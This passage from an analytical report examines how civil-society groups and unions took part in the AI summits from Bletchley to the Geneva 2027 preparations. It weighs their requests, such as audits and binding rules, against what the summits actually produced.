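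A bigger summit may not be better for critics. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* calls Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", but also the closest the summits have come to bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. Amba Kak's speech on the second day was one such encounter.

### Whether attendance lends legitimacy

Few critics directly accuse the groups that attended of lending the summits legitimacy. The AI Now Institute came closest in an essay before the New Delhi summit, when it asked of civil society, "Should we even engage?" It complained that the channels for participation were often "box-checking" and warned that "the legitimation of voluntary regimes" could create an illusion of progress while companies carried on as usual. That warning was about summits giving legitimacy to voluntary rules, and the institute only implied that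 campaigners help them do so by attending.

Other critics also left the charge implicit. Alanoca and Okolo wrote that in New Delhi "the optics of inclusion masked a more selective reality", which suggests that the people included were part of the optics. In Amnesty International's *India’s AI Impact Summit Fails to Rein in Destructive Practices* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas blamed the states and said that the summits had promoted weak forms of governance in which "industry and government deepen their alliances". Gupta thought the New Delhi summit's structure put companies on a level with governments, but he was careful not to dismiss the researchers and civil-society groups taking part "earnestly".

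The criticism has some merit, because hosts use participation as a credential. The British government called its consultation before Bletchley "ambitious and truly inclusive" in the same week that more than 100 signatories told the prime minister the opposite. A charity that attended one of the 24 events could not control that description.

However, groups could attend without giving their approval. Some of those invited to Bletchley issued a critical communique while there, and AI Now signed the open letter, attended, and criticised the companies in front of them. Ministers and executives would probably have met without civil society. A joint boycott by the best-known groups might have embarrassed a host, but few people would have noticed a small charity staying away on its own.

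AI Now answered its own question with a cautious yes. It argued that even a badly chosen summit theme can start a useful argument. Bletchley's focus on existential risk, for example, had provoked a debate about the harms AI was already causing. For the New Delhi summit, AI Now planned to work with the Aapti Institute and The Maybe on a series of conversations with critics of the industry.

### Dublin's International AI Summit

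The Irish government organised the International AI Summit, held on 14 October 2026, as a flagship event of its presidency of the Council of the European Union, and expected about 1,500 invited guests. The summit was not part of the series that began at Bletchley. Industry had much more influence over the programme than the guest lists suggest it had at Bletchley, but trade unions pressed successfully to be included.

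*At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) counted 45 speaking slots on the official agenda. Companies and business groups had 37 of them, or 82%. Seven went to three European commissioners, the Taoiseach (prime minister) Micheál Martin and three other Irish ministers. A trade unionist had the remaining slot, and there were no academics and no other civil-society speakers. A panel on health consisted of three pharmaceutical companies and an Irish biotechnology firm, with no patient group or health authority.

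The trade unionist was a late addition. On 16 July, the Financial Services Union (2026) complained that the discussion of AI in the workplace would include government, industry and researchers but no employees, and it asked the minister to invite unions. The Communications Workers' Union (CWU) circular *GSG 26-26 Workers’ AI Counter Summit* (2026), sent on 4 September, describes the summit as having no worker representatives. *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* (Carolan, 2026) reports that Irish lawmakers then challenged the minister in charge at a committee hearing, and that the organisers added a CWU speaker afterwards.

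The Financial Services Union also got a delegate's place, after criticising the government again in September and meeting Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI. In the union's *FSU will attend the EU AI Conference after securing union participation* (2026), its general secretary, John O'Connell, said, "Unions should not have to lobby Government to receive an invite".

The order of events suggests that outside pressure can win seats at a summit, particularly when it reaches people the host has to answer to. Public criticism in July had not been enough by itself. The unions also started three months ahead, whereas the Bletchley letter appeared two days before the opening, when there was little time to change the guest list.

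Private letters seem to have achieved less. In its *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026), dated 17 April, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), a public body, asked the organising department to include fundamental rights in the programme. It wrote again on 15 June because nobody had replied, according to IHREC's *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026). The commission had no speaker on the final agenda. The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit* (2026) website describes trustworthy governance as "a competitiveness advantage".

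The CWU got only a ten-minute slot, "The Changing World of Work", which it had to share with the employers' group Technology Ireland. Irish Tech News' *Workers Against Slopaganda, Workers' AI Counter-Summit* reports that the union's deputy general secretary, Ian McArdle, had already said members thought "token representation" would not give workers a meaningful seat. The union's technology workers' branch also organised a two-day counter-summit for the weekend before, and Rubin (2026) covered the workers' meeting for American public radio in *In Dublin, tech workers raise concerns about AI*.

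On 14 October delegates walked past protesters and a picket of public-sector workers, who were on strike nationwide that day. Executives dominated the agenda, as Carolan had predicted. She reported from the summit that the union had been added to the programme late, but not what its speaker said. Martin urged critics of AI to look at the positives and announced a new forum on AI's effects in the workplace, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). The forum could be more useful to the unions than half of a ten-minute slot, if they get seats on it and some control over what it discusses.

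## What taking part changed

Groups invited to the AI summits got some of what they asked for. It is much harder to tell whether attending was the reason, because governments negotiated the texts in private and many other people wanted the same things.

A reasonable test is to compare each request with the documents the summits produced and mark it met, partly met or unmet. If the host had announced a measure before a group asked for it, the request probably made little difference. If groups outside the summit were also pressing for it, a place inside may not have mattered. Even when neither is true, a match between request and outcome is only a correlation unless someone involved explains how the decision was made.

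The checks will miss some influence. The UK government published its five objectives for Bletchley on 4 September 2023, three days before the Ada Lovelace Institute published its advice and six days before the Future of Life Institute did. But the technology secretary had held a roundtable with civil-society groups the week before, so some of them may have influenced the objectives in conversations that left no public record.

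### The Future of Life Institute's requests

FLI is the easiest group to test because its Bletchley paper was so specific.

| Request | Result | Had the UK already moved? | Who else wanted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summit every six months | Partly met | It had promised a "forward process" but no timetable | Unclear |
| Agreement that the risks are severe and global | Met | Yes, in its first objective | Many AI scientists |
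| Companies' safety plans before the summit | Met by seven companies | In part, through an objective on what individual organisations should do | The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted more transparency generally |
| More public money for safety research | Partly met | In part, through an objective on research collaboration | Many AI scientists |
| Mandatory audits by third parties | Unmet at every summit | No | The communique's signatories and some AI scientists |
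| A working group to design a global agency | Unmet at every summit | No | Some academics |

FLI suggested May 2024 for the second summit, and the Seoul summit took place that month, but FLI's suggestion may not have been the reason. A week after Bletchley, the technology department was already planning a "mini virtual Summit" with South Korea within six months and a full one in France after a year, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The French summit took place three months later than planned. The gap between summits grew from about six months to nine, then twelve, and will be sixteen before Geneva. By 2025 FLI was asking only for "a regular cadence".

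The companies' safety plans are a more likely example of influence. FLI had asked only for other governments to see the plans, but on 27 October 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs. Mistral AI and xAI, which also joined the testing session at Bletchley, were not among the seven. The UK's objectives had covered company safety measures in general but had not mentioned publishing them, so FLI's more specific request came first. The UK government told Parliament that it had encouraged the companies to publish but did not say where it got the idea, so the link to FLI is only a correlation.

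No summit produced mandatory audits. At Bletchley, companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, but the UK government's statement on the session contains no penalty for companies that refuse. The promises made at Seoul were also voluntary. There, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. They also agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would stay within them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page.

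FLI wanted audits, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* similarly calls for independent third-party audits, along with mandatory registration of models above a certain capability. Support from well-known scientists was evidently not enough to get binding rules from a summit.

The summits did not set up a working group on a global agency either. The nearest equivalent is the network of national AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members agreed to work together on research, testing, guidance and sharing tools, but they cannot enforce anything. FLI's summit representative, Ima Bello, called the institutes' cooperation "a very practical outcome" of Seoul in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, and said that the network now needed a coordinator. FLI had asked for both before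 the Seoul summit, but the cooperation was already under way by then, because the UK had announced at Bletchley that its institute would work with those of other countries.

Concordia AI's request for red lines at Seoul has a similar problem with timing. On the day its chief executive addressed the ministers, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The speech was probably too late to affect either that agreement or the companies' own promises about thresholds, since officials usually settle a ministerial text before the ministers meet and the companies had made their promises the day before.

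The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has been modest about its influence. Its paper for the Paris summit reviewed progress since Bletchley, including the testing plan, the companies' promises and the new institutes, but claimed credit for only one item, the rules for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act. FLI attributed those rules, which came from a legislature rather than a summit, "in large part" to its own advocacy and that of other civil-society groups. The paper also recounts what FLI had asked for at Bletchley but leaves out hard law, mandatory audits and the global agency. Those were the requests that would have bound companies or governments, and the summits had not met them.

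### Broader safety and binding rules

Davies and Birtwistle wanted governments to define AI safety broadly, and the summit's declaration included some of the wording they wanted. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU recognised that human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy needed attention. They called these issues "critically important" and noted that people already encounter AI in housing, employment and justice.

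The declaration's agenda for action is much narrower. It is about frontier AI and has two parts: building a shared scientific understanding of safety risks and developing national policies to deal with them. On rights and fairness, the governments mainly welcomed work in other international bodies. They acknowledged the wider harms but took on little new work to address them, so this request was partly met.

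The broader wording was not in the UK's original objectives, so the Ada Lovelace Institute may have influenced it. But the open letter's signatories and some governments wanted something similar. The EU was finishing its AI Act, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. Sunak said on 26 October that work on frontier AI should go alongside action on immediate harms. The communique, unlike the other documents, almost certainly had no effect on the declaration, because its signatories issued it on the day governments agreed the text.

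The communique's main demand, for enforceable rules in place of voluntary measures, was not met at the summit, where governments spoke instead of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. FLI had also asked the UK to bring forward AI legislation. A week after the summit, the UK government promised only to respond by the end of the year to an earlier consultation on AI regulation.

The UK government's summary as chair did record the request for binding rules. It listed eight "more ambitious policies" for later summits to discuss. "Multiple participants" had suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Others had suggested that developers should prove some models safe before releasing them, and that testing should continue after release because some risks depend on how people use a system. FLI and the Ada Lovelace Institute had published much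 the same ideas in September. The summary does not name the people who raised these ideas, and they could have been ministers. Six months later in Seoul, the companies' promises were still voluntary.

Invited groups disagreed with some in industry about whether voluntary promises are a step toward law. Matt Davies, taking up the Ada Lovelace Institute's comparison with medicines, told Computer Weekly that regulators first got the power to block sales and detailed standards followed. In a voluntary system, he said, companies "have all the leverage" because they can walk away. Governments may then find it hard to change rules that companies wrote for themselves. Jamie Moles of the cyber security firm ExtraHop was also unimpressed by the companies' promises, but thought the technology should develop further before governments intervened. If Davies is right, some of the partly met requests may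 have made binding rules harder to get.

The clearest movement toward the communique's priorities was a small grant programme. The communique had asked for research on AI in the settings where people use it, and at Seoul the UK announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", meaning the effects of AI on society as a whole. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, which had helped organise the open letter from outside Bletchley, also welcomed the programme as a chance to study work, public services and market concentration. Groups inside and outside the summits had wanted this kind of research, and no published account shows which of them the government listened to.

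Leaders at Seoul promised to "actively" include a wide range of stakeholders in discussions of AI. Davies said the lack of trade unions and civil society at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied". The new safety institutes also had little contact with civil society at leadership or board level, where civil-society groups might have helped set priorities.

### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement, the summit's main text, was closer to what many civil-society groups wanted to discuss. Its signatories supported inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI and wanted to avoid market concentration. About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom, where many of the most active invited groups are based, declined. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national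 security.

FLI did not get the red lines it had asked for at the Paris summit. It had also asked companies to publish their safety frameworks before the summit, but according to TechRepublic, the companies had already promised at Seoul to release their risk thresholds by then.

FLI's request for an independent AI foundation with a fund for public-interest models fared better. France launched Current AI, the foundation that Access Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute both welcomed. But one of France's working groups had been covering public-interest AI since the previous summer, and FLI didn't send its first advice until November. FLI also wrote of "bringing forward" a foundation, which suggests that it may have known of a plan. Civil-society organisations had seats in the working group for months, so it is a more plausible route for influence, but it is still unclear which members proposed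 what.

More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration. Hickok and colleagues report that it was widely welcomed for its attention to national control over AI, wider access to computing infrastructure and support for local innovation. They criticize it for not addressing human rights and for having no way to track whether countries keep their voluntary promises. Having so few obligations probably made the declaration easier for the United States to sign.

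India's working groups published their results, but Hickok and her co-authors conclude that the broader participation did little to connect academic and civil-society discussions to decisions about the main agenda and outcomes. They give no example of a working-group proposal that reached the declaration.

The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance were unusually well placed to find an effect of taking part. Sarkar (2026) reports in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* that they held preparatory meetings on four continents and two days of events in New Delhi, with more than 21 sessions and about 120 speakers. The declaration's emphasis on access for poorer countries matched many of their concerns, but India, as the first host from the Global Majority, had its own reasons to want that emphasis. The Global Network Initiative claims to have helped make the summit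 more open, which concerns access to the summit rather than the declaration's text.

### What officials and participants have said

The closest thing to official testimony is the UK government's update to Parliament. In it, the government said the discussions before Bletchley had "informed and enriched our conclusions" and allowed many voices to be heard in "shaping the key policy decisions". But it named no group or decision, and it had an interest in claiming this influence because a week earlier the open letter had accused it of leaving people out.

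In their published accounts, the hosts do not credit any particular invited group with changing a summit text. The groups have not convincingly claimed such a change either, though they have every reason to publicize one. The lack of a convincing claim is weak evidence against influence, since a charity that wants another invitation may prefer to let ministers take the credit. Successive drafts of the declarations, with a record of who asked for each change, would be much better evidence.

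Academics clearly shaped one outcome, a report on the state of the science. Governments backed the report at Bletchley, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a group of academics in writing it. The interim version, which governments at Seoul welcomed unanimously, covered bias and scams as well as biological weapons and loss of control. Thirty countries, the UN and the EU backed the full report in January 2025. It gave governments something like the common understanding of risk that FLI had wanted. But the academics' influence came from the UK's commission, which did not depend on a seat at the summit, and the report does not oblige anyone to act on its findings.

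### Preparations for Geneva

The next summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. It has promised that sponsors will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

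The Swiss government involved civil society early by inviting the ICT4Peace Foundation, a non-profit, to organise a launch workshop in Zurich in April 2026. The workshop had 40 participants from government, business, universities and civil society (ICT4Peace, 2026), and an online call for ideas brought in another 55 submissions. The resulting report, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), recommended that the summit produce a few practical tools, rather than another declaration, for people to use afterwards. Contributors also wanted to know how the organisers would choose participants and what they would do with the advice.

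The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance had already published a longer list of reforms in Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*. Switzerland had adopted only some of them by mid-August 2026:

| Reform sought | What Switzerland had announced |
|---|---|
| Regular, open consultations on a published timetable | "Road to Geneva" consultations open to civil society, and a website with a timeline |
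| Several ways to contribute before the summit | Pre-events that organisers can list on the summit website |
| A formal role in drafting the agenda and outcomes, for example through working groups | Nothing specific |
| A public archive of submissions, with explanations of how they affected decisions | Nothing specific |
| Visa and travel support, especially for people from the Global Majority | Nothing specific |
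| A review of promises from earlier summits | Nothing specific |

*Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, describes the measures in the first two rows, which are the easiest for a host to grant. The others would require the host to spend more money or give up more control, but BAKOM may still add them. In July, Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of the preparations, called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes in AI governance, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chairs this year, and did not announce any new rights for groups attending the summit.

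The promise about sponsors, however, goes beyond anything on the two organisations' list. It should limit one way companies could shape the agenda, though it does not cover their access to officials.

Switzerland chose the summit's two priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use of AI, in August, before most of the consultations took place. The April workshop and submissions could have influenced that choice, and the government's aim of partnerships that last "beyond the summit" resembles their advice. But Swiss diplomats moderated the workshop and supplied the questions, so either side may have got its ideas from the other. Human rights and humanitarian law, which many contributors had stressed, are not among the headline priorities.

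Binding rules remain the hardest request to win. In the autumn, Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the Swiss parliament, and 14 colleagues proposed using the summit to start work on a legally binding agreement to control severe risks from the most powerful AI. The government partly shared their concern but rejected the motion in November, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).
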